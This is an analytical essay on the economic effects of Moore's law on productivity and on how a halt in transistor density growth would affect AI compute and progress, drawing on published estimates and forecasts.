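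Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and Bureau of Labor Statistics made a similar calculation for total output, which Matthew Klein (2020) reported in Barron's. They found that the US economy grew by about 4.3 per cent a year in the second half of the 1990s, and that more than 1.4 percentage points of this came from more efficient computer manufacturing, other businesses' investment in hardware and, to a lesser extent, software. Thompson cites an estimate that IT has provided about a third of labour productivity gains since the 1970s (Pethokoukis and Thompson).

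Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) dated the slowdown in US labour productivity growth to the mid-2000s. They estimated that IT contributed less than half as much to that growth after 2004 as it had in the preceding decade, which was close to its contribution before 1995. The boom of 1995–2004 therefore looks more like the exception than the slow years before and after it.

*Moore's Law and Learning-by-Doing* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, January 2002) noted that computer prices were falling much faster than the prices of electric or diesel machinery ever had, and concluded that growth in the coming decades should be very fast. But productivity growth halved within a few years. A fall in the price of computing raises output in proportion to computing's share of income, and this share can shrink if firms do not buy enough extra computing to make up for the lower price.

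Growth accounting doesn't show what would have happened without computers. If a retailer uses them to reorganise its deliveries, the gain may appear as total factor productivity (TFP) in retailing, and growth accounting then understates computing's effect. It overstates the effect if firms would have found other good uses for the money they spent on computers.

### The multicore natural experiment

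Thompson points out that Moore's law is hard to study statistically because it was so steady. His study uses the one abrupt change available, the industry's switch in the mid-2000s from ever faster processors to multicore ones. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), a summary on an MIT website, describes the study's design.

The switch surprised firms and affected them unequally. Some used software that could divide its work among several cores, while others relied on software that needed one fast core. Thompson compared the two groups before and after the switch and found that the second group benefited much less from later improvements in chips.

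Suppose, for example, that productivity growth falls from 2 to 1.8 per cent a year at firms with suitable software and from 2 to 1.3 per cent at the others. A recession or a rise in oil prices would affect both groups, so subtracting one fall from the other removes its effect. The remaining 0.5 percentage points are the effect of lacking suitable software, provided that growth would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

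That condition is the main weakness. Firms choose their software, and those with parallel programs may also have had better engineers or faster-growing markets. The comparison also measures the difference between two groups of firms, not the effect on the whole economy. If firms with parallel programs took customers from the others, part of the difference is a transfer of business between firms.

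Even so, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the growth accounts, and it helps separate the effects of density from those of performance. Transistor counts kept rising after 2004, so if they were what mattered to firms, both groups should have continued to benefit about equally.

### Smaller and lighter electronics

Faster computing is not the only way in which transistor scaling can raise output. Smaller electronics also fit into more products, and Azar built a model to isolate this effect. In the model, a manufacturer chooses a set of components, or recipe, that has to respect a weight limit:

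**sum of (number of each component × its weight) ≤ weight limit of the product**

A car limited to 4,000 pounds cannot include a 5,500-pound supercomputer, but it can include a 2-pound control unit, a half-pound GPS receiver and a 0.06-pound camera. Each feasible recipe has its own productivity, which the model draws at random from a distribution with occasional very high values. A manufacturer with more recipes to choose from is more likely to find an unusually good one.

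A manufacturer that can include or omit each of n light components has 2^n recipes, so each new optional component doubles the number of recipes. Azar estimated that one per cent more recipes raises an industry's productivity by 0.004 per cent. Doubling the number of recipes therefore raises productivity by about 0.3 per cent (2^0.004 = 1.0028), and ten new optional components raise it by about 2.8 per cent.

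To apply the model, Azar combined a dataset of product weights with tables of what each US industry buys from the others, and simulated how the feasible recipes changed as semiconductors shrank. He concludes that miniaturisation raised productivity by 0.07 to 0.12 per cent a year between 1960 and 2019, or 12 to 19 per cent of all TFP growth. For 1990–2019 the range is 0.12 to 0.20 per cent a year, or 19 to 30 per cent of the total. Only the upper figures include gains that one industry passes on to its customers. The 1960–2019 estimates imply that productivity in 2019 would have been 4 to 7 per cent lower if electronics had become just as powerful but stayed as large as in the 1960s.

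The timing matches the history of computer adoption. New recipes in manufacturing peaked in the 1970s, because aircraft and industrial machines were big enough to hold the computers of the time. In other industries, they peaked in the late 1990s and early 2000s, after personal computers and then laptops had spread. From the mid-2000s, the contribution to productivity is negligible. By then electronics already fitted into nearly everything, and shrinking a control unit from 2 pounds to 1 saves only one pound in a 4,000-pound car.

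Azar assumes, however, that semiconductors halved in size every 18 months from the 1960s onwards, which gives 39 halvings by 2019. Density actually doubled every two to three years, which gives 20 to 30. The estimate also depends on a correlation between the simulated number of recipes and productivity, and anything else that spread through the economy in the same years, such as the internet, could produce a similar pattern. But Azar deliberately excludes the benefits of faster chips and larger memories from the model, so its estimates cover only part of what transistor scaling contributed.

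### Mismeasured prices

Computing may have raised output after 2004 without the increase appearing in the statistics. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as good, the index should fall by half. If the index falls by less, recorded output and productivity are too low.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tested this for processors. They matched chips' release prices to their scores on SPEC's benchmarks, which cover whole-number and floating-point work and measure both the speed of a single task and the total throughput of all cores. They then estimated how quickly the cost of computation fell in three periods, with breaks fixed at 2005 and 2015. A second set of estimates adds GPUs. Nobody has good data on GPUs' share of the world's computing, so Coyle and Hampton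 tried several assumptions, with the share at the end of the last period ranging from 5 to 50 per cent.

They state the declines in base-10 logarithms, so a fall they give as 1.4 per cent a year is really about 3 per cent. The table converts their estimates into ordinary annual percentages.

| Period | Fall in cost, processors | Fall in cost, processors and GPUs | Fall in official chip price index |
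|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | 36% | 6% |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 19–21% | 5% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 4–17% | 3% |

The official index clearly missed much of the progress before 2015. According to *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*, Oliner had suspected this because chips kept getting more powerful while official prices stopped falling quickly. But the same table is evidence against mismeasurement as an explanation of the slowdown, because the gap between the true and official rates was 30 points before 2005 and 14 points afterwards. Correcting it would raise growth more in the earlier period and make the slowdown look larger.

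Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf made this argument in 2016 for IT as a whole. Mismeasurement was already large in 1995–2004. The United States also produced more of its own hardware then, so errors in hardware prices had a larger effect on its measured output.

Coyle and Hampton cite contrary evidence from a 2023 study by Byrne and others, which measured the chip industry's output by counting transistors. It found a smaller boom in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown from the late 2000s than official figures show. But this result covers only one industry, and most chips go into other products. If chip makers produced more than the statistics record, computer makers also used more, so correcting the figures would lower computer makers' measured productivity. Much of the correction therefore cancels out for the economy as a whole.

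Free digital services are harder to measure. The price of sending a byte of data in Britain fell by about 90 per cent in the decade from 2010, but a byte of film is worth less to most people than a byte of a medical record. Many apps are free and barely count towards GDP. These services surely have value that the statistics miss, but to explain the whole slowdown in the United States, the missing value would have had to grow by an amount equal to 17 per cent of measured output within ten years of 2004.

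Coyle and Hampton also conclude that slower progress in computing cannot explain the productivity slowdown because it came ten years too late. Their own estimates don't support this. The cost of computation fell by 36 per cent a year before 2005 and by 19 per cent a year afterwards, and the change is statistically significant on three of their four benchmarks. The growth of throughput, before any adjustment for price, did not slow until 2015.

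If firms' spending on computing stayed constant, computing had a 4 per cent share of income and all computing prices followed processor prices, the slower fall in prices would have cut growth by about 1.0 percentage point a year. That is nearly two thirds of the decline in labour productivity growth. If processors were a quarter of the cost of computing and the price trend for the rest did not change, the effect would be about 0.24 points. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end of this range, but slower progress in computing remains a plausible partial cause of the decline.

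### Delayed adoption and exhausted gains

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson think productivity gains from digital technology arrive late because firms first have to retrain staff, rewrite software and redesign how they work. The national accounts record little of this effort as investment. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns five of them to a reorganisation for two years. Its output falls by 5 per cent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops. If the reorganisation later raises output by 10 per cent, productivity follows a J-shaped curve.

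This explanation fits the years before 1995 well. Firms bought computers in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth sped up only after firms had connected the machines and changed their procedures. The explanation is less convincing for the mid-2000s, when firms had already had two decades to adapt. Cloud computing, smartphones and machine learning might have required a second round of hidden investment. But the explanation doesn't predict when the payoff will come, so a long period of slow growth cannot refute it.

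Evidence from Sweden is mixed. In *Parallel Development*, Edquist (2007) compared the spread of electric motors with that of information and communication technology (ICT) in Swedish manufacturing. He found no evidence that early adopters of either technology contributed more to productivity growth on average, as they should have if slow adoption were the main obstacle. The gains from the ICT revolution were considerably larger in the industries that produced the technology. But in *Swedish Lessons*, Edquist and Henrekson (2015) studied 47 industries from 1993 to 2012 and found that ICT capital was significantly associated with value added in most of their tests.

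In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Robert Gordon argues that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine changed far more of daily life and work than computers did. He also argues that offices had largely finished replacing paper with computers by the mid-2000s, and that more computing power made little difference to how people worked after that.

Azar supports Gordon on the timing, finding by a different method that the benefits of smaller electronics ran out around 2005. Coyle and Hampton ask why firms kept adopting digital technology so eagerly if it did so little for them. They think the obstacle is how firms are organised, and cite research suggesting that only a minority turn the technology into higher productivity.

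Gordon and Brynjolfsson disagree most clearly about later productivity growth. Gordon thinks the gains were exhausted, so growth should have stayed low, whereas Brynjolfsson thinks they were only delayed, so it should have recovered. Labour productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since 2019, which slightly favours Brynjolfsson's view, but this is still well below the 1995–2004 rate, and the pandemic distorted the early part of the period.

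### Slow sectors and the limits they set

Even if computing power raises productivity enormously wherever firms use it, the rest of the economy limits how much total output grows. The economist William Baumol illustrated this in the 1960s with the string quartet, which takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did when it was written. As other work becomes more productive and wages rise, such activities become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending.

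Suppose people spend half their working time making goods and half caring for others, and want the two in fixed proportions. If goods become ten times as easy to make and care does not change, output per worker rises by a factor of

**1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8**

If goods took no work to make, output would only double. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with care corresponding to the serial part of the program. By the same calculation, if computing makes up 4 per cent of all costs, making it free would raise output by at most 4.2 per cent (1/0.96 ≈ 1.042), unless people found new uses for computing.

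Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. In their model, growth can stay steady even as machines take over more and more tasks, because the automated tasks become so cheap that they make up little of the value of output. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve.

Baumol's effect is real, but it shifts spending towards slow sectors too gradually to explain the sudden slowdown of the mid-2000s. Growth also fell within the fast sectors, which a change in the mix of sectors cannot cause. Coyle and Hampton cite a finding for Britain that labour productivity growth in information and communication more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019, although it was the fastest-growing sector in both periods.

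How tightly slow sectors limit growth depends on how easily firms can replace other inputs with computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model,

**computing's share ÷ the other inputs' share = constant × (computing ÷ other inputs)^((σ − 1)/σ)**

Suppose computing starts with a share of 4 per cent and grows tenfold relative to everything else. If σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and computing's share falls to 0.4 per cent, so growth of 20 per cent a year in computing then adds less than 0.1 percentage points to output growth. If σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the share rises to nearly 12 per cent, so the same growth adds 2.3 points. When σ is above 1, steady growth in computing therefore makes the whole economy grow faster and faster.

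In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether computing was replacing other inputs easily enough to speed up economic growth. If it were, capital's share of income should be rising and productivity growth should be accelerating, among other signs. Most of the signs were missing, and Nordhaus concluded that such an acceleration in economic growth was not near.

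By 2026, labour's share of US output had fallen to its lowest level since the series began in 1947, with The Tribune reporting 53.0 per cent for the third quarter. But the share was falling long before generative AI, and economists still dispute why. US productivity growth has not exceeded its 1995–2004 rate.

### AI in the productivity data

Recent quarterly figures have encouraged claims that AI is already raising productivity. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026), a Reuters report, reported that US labour productivity grew at an annualised 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and that an AI spending boom had probably fuelled the growth. In the third quarter of 2026, growth was 3.6 per cent.

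These rates are weak evidence on their own, because annualising multiplies the noise in a single quarter by about four. Productivity rose by 1.9 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2025. It grew at annualised rates of 4.1 and 4.9 per cent in the second and third quarters, so it must have fallen at an average annualised rate of about 0.7 per cent in the two quarters before them. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.1 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, a change as large as the difference in average growth between the business cycle of 2007–2019 and the present one.

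An AI spending boom is different from AI making workers more productive. When a company builds a data centre, GDP includes the construction work and any equipment made in the country as soon as they are produced, whether or not the AI systems inside turn out to be useful. The new capital also raises labour productivity, but not total factor productivity (TFP). US TFP grew by an unremarkable 0.8 per cent in 2025.

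Output per hour can rise for a while simply because firms put off hiring. The US economy added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2.0 million in 2024. Economists in The Business Times attributed the slowdown partly to trade and immigration policy and partly to firms that were investing heavily in AI and were unsure how many people they needed.

The 2025 figures give a rough upper limit on the immediate elasticity of US TFP with respect to the world's stock of AI computing power. That stock tripled during the year, while US TFP rose 0.8 per cent. If AI had caused the whole rise, the elasticity would have been about 0.007 (0.8 divided by 110, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of 3). AI surely caused only part of the rise, so the immediate elasticity was lower. The effect of chips installed in 2025 may come later.

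Studies of particular tasks find much larger effects. Software provides the best evidence because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. The upper figure implies an elasticity of releases with respect to coding activity of about 0.25 (ln 1.3 ÷ ln 2.8).

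Amdahl's law suggests one reason for the gap. If coding originally took up 36 per cent of the work, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while leaving everything else unchanged, releases would rise 1.3-fold. The other 64 per cent would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. This is a simplification, since more coding activity may include more discarded attempts, and a release can be large or trivial. But under these assumptions, a model that wrote code instantly and did nothing else would raise releases by at most 56 per cent (1/0.64). Larger gains would require AI to speed up reviewing and testing as well.

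## What a halt in transistor scaling would do to AI progress

Transistors are made of atoms, so they cannot shrink forever. Many people infer that AI progress must slow once transistors stop shrinking, because chips would stop improving and the compute that AI depends on would become too expensive to keep growing. Several detailed versions of this argument date from the early 2020s, and enough has happened since to check parts of them.

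### Epoch AI's plateau model

The link from smaller transistors to better chips is most explicit in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a statistical model of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI started with 21 features of each GPU and kept two, the number of cores and the process size, which is the node's name in nanometres. The fitted equation is

**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)**

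Doubling the number of cores raises performance by 89 per cent, and halving the process size raises it by 32 per cent. The number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years, so performance grew by about 34 per cent a year. The added cores account for four fifths of that growth, but most of them were possible only because transistors had shrunk.

The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. Process size stops falling somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres (a silicon atom is roughly 0.4 nanometres across). Designers can then add cores only by building each one from fewer transistors, and past GPUs have needed at least 600,000 per core. Epoch AI ran the model 1,000 times with different limits. The median date when transistors stop shrinking was 2030, and the median date when designers stop adding cores was 2033. The model projects that performance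 will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU does 0.8 × 10¹⁴ such operations a second, already close to the bottom of that range. But the model leaves out matrix units. With them, the same GPU does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, 31 times its 32-bit rate. Even if the forecast is right, it applies to a kind of arithmetic that matters less and less for AI. The model also excludes three-dimensional chips and assumes that GPUs stay about the same size, whereas Blackwell Ultra consists of two large dies.

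Another problem is that the model treats a node's name as a length. Epoch AI defends this by showing that names and the smallest transistor dimension fell together in the past. TSMC's A14 node, planned for 2028, is 1.4 nanometres by name, about halfway down the model's range of limits, yet the gates on chips of that generation will still be tens of nanometres apart. The names will reach the supposed limit while transistors still have physical room to shrink. The model also assumes that shrinking continues at its old pace and then stops, but density growth slowed to about 13 per cent a year after 2020 and did not stop. AI chips kept improving through that slowdown, which is evidence against the second step of the argument.

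### Constantin's memory limit

Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*, published in Asterisk in 2023, covers all four steps. She gives two reasons why transistors should stop shrinking within a decade. When a gate is only 4 or 5 nanometres long, the energy that switches it is close to the energy of random thermal motion, so the transistor starts to switch by accident. It is also hard to print features much smaller than the wavelength of the light used. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the chip industry's roadmap, expected photolithography to reach its limit around 2029.

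Constantin did not think chips had to stop improving at that point. She estimated that three-dimensional designs could raise density at least tenfold by 2030 and that specialised chips might bring a further speed gain of up to tenfold. In her pessimistic scenario, peak speed rises 100-fold by 2030 and then stops rising. In a more hopeful one, it rises 100,000-fold by 2040. (She describes this as a rise from nearly a teraflop to hundreds of exaflops, but that would be eight orders of magnitude, so she presumably meant a petaflop.) Density is not on course for a tenfold gain, since TSMC plans to increase it by only about 30 per cent between the end of 2025 and 2029.

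Her lowest forecast was based on the limits of memory bandwidth. Over 20 years, DRAM bandwidth had risen 30-fold, while arithmetic speed had risen 90,000-fold. She reasoned that a six-month training run with 60 per cent utilisation spends about two and a half months moving data. If developers let that time no more than double, training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. She wrote that, in that case, GPT-5 would arrive in 2040.

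OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The name alone is weak evidence against the forecast, but the compute figures also contradict it. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives for GPT-4. Training compute therefore passed Constantin's limit for 2040 about 15 years early. Stacked memory improved faster than the ordinary DRAM in her calculation. More importantly, every GPU has its own memory, so a developer that buys more GPUs also gets more total bandwidth. However, Constantin's forecast applied only if memory was the bottleneck, and she expected 100- to 1,000-fold growth by 2030 if engineers could ease that constraint.

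### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, include hardware limits in their forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They multiply the probabilities of ten necessary events, each conditional on the earlier ones, and estimate a 0.4 per cent chance of reaching it by 2043.

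Hardware mainly affects one requirement, that running an AI equivalent to one person should cost less than $25 an hour. They give this a probability of 16 per cent. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers are about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient. Because no successor to the transistor is in sight, they expect hardware to improve by at most about two orders of magnitude in 15 years.

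A 100-fold improvement in 15 years is 36 per cent a year, almost exactly the long-run trend in price-performance, so their forecast does not assume that chips stop improving. They are pessimistic because of the size of the gap they start with. They are very unsure of that size, giving a one-in-five chance that AGI needs either more than 10,000 times as much computing as a brain or less than a ten-thousandth as much. Even if the cost requirement were certain to be met, their other nine estimates would give a probability of only 2.5 per cent.

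It is too early to judge Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast for 2043, but its estimate of future costs already looks weak. The price of reaching a fixed test score has recently fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, mostly because of better algorithms and competition. At that rate, the price falls 25- to 100-fold in two years, as much as they allow for hardware in 15 years. This does not refute their forecast, because test scores are much easier to reach than their standard of doing nearly all human work. But an estimate of future costs based on brains and transistors leaves out what has lowered costs most.

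### The case for continued progress

In 2021, optimists could point out that density on leading chips had doubled about every two and a half years for half a century, even though people had predicted the end of Moore's law for much of that time. The industry's roadmap implied a density of about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, 20 times that of Nvidia's GPUs at the time. After that, manufacturers could in principle stack layers. A chip 30 millimetres square with 100 layers at that density would hold about 90 trillion transistors. If shrinking did end, buyers with enough money could still get more compute by buying more chips.

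Four years later, transistor density had grown much less than that case implied, rising only about 35 per cent in the densest chips. The roadmap had delayed 8-nanometre-wide wires from 2028 to 2033. Blackwell Ultra has about 121 million transistors per square millimetre, an eighth of the density once expected for 2028.

The optimists' largest oversight was SRAM, the memory on the chip itself, which later almost stopped shrinking. They had given it little attention and had identified DRAM as the memory most likely to hold computing back. They also had high hopes for new types of memory, but nearly all of these have since received little attention, and manufacturers mostly made taller stacks of ordinary DRAM instead. The prediction about money held up best. AI compute kept growing quickly, as the optimists had said it would, but higher spending contributed far more than the density they had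 relied on.

Kressel argues that computers can keep improving even if density no longer grows at its old pace. He accepts that transistor shrinking is nearly over and lists other ways to improve a computer: rearranging the layers inside a chip, placing memory and logic closer together in one package, replacing copper connections with optical ones, and sharing large machines through cloud services. Industry sources told him to expect density to double every ten years instead of every two, which is growth of 7 per cent a year. TSMC's plans up to 2029 imply 6 to 8 per cent.

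Kressel adds that chips make up a falling share of the cost of most electronic systems because software costs more and more. In AI data centres, however, servers make up most of the cost. In a breakdown in the discussion under Nesov's post, they account for about $34,000 of the roughly $49,000 per GPU that a large H100 installation costs. Savings on buildings and cabling can therefore reduce costs less for AI than for electronics in general, although better packaging also makes servers cheaper.

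### Density's share of effective compute

The effect of a halt depends on how much rising transistor density has contributed to the growth in compute. Density grew 19 per cent a year between the P100 and the GB300, which accounts for at most about 12 per cent of the doublings in training compute (ln 1.19 ÷ ln 4.17). Its share of effective compute is smaller, because effective compute also includes algorithmic progress. The table shows this share for different assumed rates of algorithmic progress. The last column uses the density growth of 7 per cent a year that manufacturers now plan.

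| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Density's share at 19% a year | Density's share at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2× | 12% | 5% |
| 2× | 8.3× | 8% | 3% |
| 3× | 12.5× | 7% | 3% |
| 6× | 25× | 5% | 2% |
| 10× | 42× | 5% | 2% |

With the central estimate of 3-fold algorithmic progress, transistor density supplied about one doubling in 14, or about 7 per cent. The large uncertainty about algorithmic progress moves this share only between 5 and 8 per cent. If heat rather than space was the real limit on these chips, all these shares roughly halve.

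### Why the share may understate density's importance

Like the growth accounts for computers, these shares do not show what would have happened without one of the sources, because the other sources might then have grown less too.

Spending is the most obvious case. Some of the growth that the accounts credit to it happened because chips had become cheap enough to buy in such large numbers. Price-performance improved 37-fold between the P100 and the GB300. Hyperscalers expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. Suppose half of that went to GB300s. Nobody would have bought the same computing power at the P100's price-performance, because it would have cost about $13 trillion, more than a tenth of world output.

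A simple formula captures this. If spending is proportional to price-performance raised to the power η, then

**compute = spending × price-performance ∝ price-performance^(1 + η)**

If η = 0, developers spend the same amount whatever compute costs, and the accounting share is correct. If η = 1, they spend twice as much when a dollar buys twice as much compute, and density's true share of training compute is 24 per cent instead of 12. If developers need a fixed amount of compute, η = −1, so they spend more when chips are worse, and density has no effect on how much compute they use.

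The boom of 2023 suggests that other things matter more than performance per dollar in the short run. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about 6-fold that year, while performance per dollar hardly improved. Buyers had seen ChatGPT and expected revenue. Over a decade, η is probably above zero, because no expected revenue would have justified paying 37 times as much.

Algorithms may depend on compute as well, since researchers need it to find and test improvements. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this dependence to its limit. In their model, the time horizon is a function of training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, A. Algorithms improve according to

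**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is the return to experimenting and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows steadily, A settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's compute, the growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute. Halve one and the other halves.

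To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope, or elasticity, was similar in both families, at about 0.45. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the families, or 95 per cent after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The same data imply algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold.

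The test supports the assumed link between compute and time horizons, but it does not test the most important assumption here, that algorithms would stop improving without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which researchers contribute too. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would then slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

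### Three scenarios over four years

Suppose that without a halt, recent trends would continue for four years. Training compute grows 5-fold a year, or 625-fold over the four years, because spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold a year and each year a dollar buys 1.43 times as much compute as the year before. Algorithms improve 3-fold a year.

*Density stops growing but design improves.* Removing density's 19 per cent a year from the growth in price-performance leaves 20 per cent a year, which comes from better chip design, larger packages and cheaper production. This is a severe test because density no longer grows that fast. Compute still grows 4.2-fold a year and reaches 312 times its starting level. It reaches 625 times its starting level about six months late.

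*Price-performance stops improving.* Developers can get more compute only by spending more. If spending growth is unaffected, training compute grows 150-fold in four years and reaches 625-fold about 14 months late. If spending responds to price-performance with η = 1, it grows only 2.4-fold a year, and compute grows 36-fold over the four years.

*Price-performance and spending growth both stop.* The largest training run stays the same size, and all further progress has to come from algorithms.

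The next table shows how many times effective compute doubles in each scenario, as a percentage of the doublings there would have been if the trends had continued, assuming that price-performance doesn't affect spending. Algorithmic progress continues at 3-fold a year in the third column and slows in proportion to compute in the last column, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

| Scenario | Training compute after four years | Progress if algorithms are independent | Progress if algorithms follow compute |
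|---|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | 625× | 100% | 100% |
| Density stops, design improves | 312× | 94% | 89% |
| Price-performance stops | 150× | 87% | 78% |
| Price-performance and spending growth both stop | 1× | 41% | 0% in the long run |

Zero is too low an estimate for four years, because algorithms would not stop improving at once. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if AI companies froze both compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. With constant experimental compute, the rate in the equation above falls as 1/(1 + t/τ), where τ is the time it takes to halve. Algorithms would then improve 11- to 16-fold over the four years, compared with 81-fold at an unchanged rate. That is about a quarter of the progress expected on trend.

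The first two scenarios look mild when expressed as time horizons. If horizons now double every four months and their growth is proportional to that of compute, the doubling time would lengthen to about four and a half months without density gains and to just over five months without any gains in price-performance. An end to spending growth would slow progress far more than either, and it could happen for reasons unrelated to transistors.

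### Published forecasts of a compute slowdown

The published forecasts of a slowdown also attribute it to spending. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its rate since 2018. In their model, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards, and AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% time horizon of one month is delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

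If returns to compute diminish as models grow, the delays get even longer. The Llama and Qwen data show some signs of this, and allowing for it raises the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

The forecast relies on compute and time horizons both having grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. METR's later measurements fit this less well, because horizons began to lengthen faster in 2024 without a matching change in training compute. During a slowdown, developers might find new ways to turn compute into capability, as they did with reasoning models. Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that AI systems will not speed up research enough to make up for scarce compute.

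OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. Nesov expected the company's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs in 2026. That would be about 160 times the computing power in four years, or growth of 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of such a system rises about 2.35-fold a year. He estimates that the next systems would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks the first is barely plausible and the second impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

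Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, it would take another 22 years, until 2050, to grow 2,000-fold again. A commenter thinks the slowdown would be milder, with chip production growing 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit of silicon 1.2-fold. Together these give 1.56-fold growth a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2045. Nesov replies that even if competition eliminated chip makers' profit margins, this would save less than three years.

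Transistor density matters much more in this later period. While spending is booming, density growth supplies about 12 per cent of the doublings in training compute. When spending is flat and compute grows 1.4-fold a year, density would supply half of the doublings if it grew 19 per cent a year, and a fifth if it grew 7 per cent. Without density growth, the second 2,000-fold increase in compute would take about 47 years in the first case and 28 in the second. The argument from transistors is therefore weak as a forecast for the next few years but considerably stronger for the 2030s and 2040s, if AI has not transformed the economy by then.

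Training text could run short at about the same time. Nesov calculates that the largest model of 2028 would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens if it used an efficient design in which only a small part of the model processes each token. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed when he wrote contained 36 to 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text a few times with little loss, but not the 35 or more times this model would need. He therefore expects the second 2,000-fold increase in compute to improve pre-training less than the first.

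He was also unsure whether reinforcement learning could create new abilities or only bring out those that pre-training had already produced. Capability has continued to rise quickly since then, which makes the second possibility less likely but does not rule it out. Epoch AI also expects a slowdown, but its reason is that data centres and chip factories take years to build. All of these forecasts could prove correct even if transistors keep shrinking.

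### Physical limits on energy per operation

Over the longer run, the harder limit may be energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations a conventional chip could ever perform per joule. They divide the energy of one operation into two parts:

**energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

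The first part is the energy lost in switching transistors. Landauer's principle sets a minimum of a few times 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit at room temperature, and a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times as much. A 4-bit operation takes at least 30 switches and, with realistic overheads, perhaps 3,000. The second part is the energy to charge the wires between transistors. Leakage is usually small enough to ignore.

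Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range and drew thousands of random combinations. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit performance, they divided by 16, because the work of multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. This puts the limit at about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of 5, so the true limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times.

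Blackwell Ultra, at its maximum rated power, does about 1.8 trillion 16-bit operations per joule or 10.7 trillion 4-bit ones. The estimated limit allows a further 160-fold improvement for 16-bit operations and 440-fold for 4-bit operations. The efficiency of leading AI chips has been improving by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate they would reach the limit in 15 to 18 years. If the estimate is too low or too high by a factor of 5, they would reach it about five years later or sooner.

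However, much of that room depends on smaller transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate that the average wire length per transistor is about 240 nanometres today and assume it could shrink to between 12.5 and 190. If transistors keep their present size, the wires stay long, and designers must save energy in other ways. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the energy per operation. Some researchers put the most efficient voltage at about 0.2 volts, which would cut the energy 12-fold. But transistors switch slowly at that voltage, so a data centre would need many more chips to do the same work. Simpler circuits could also help, since an H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier.

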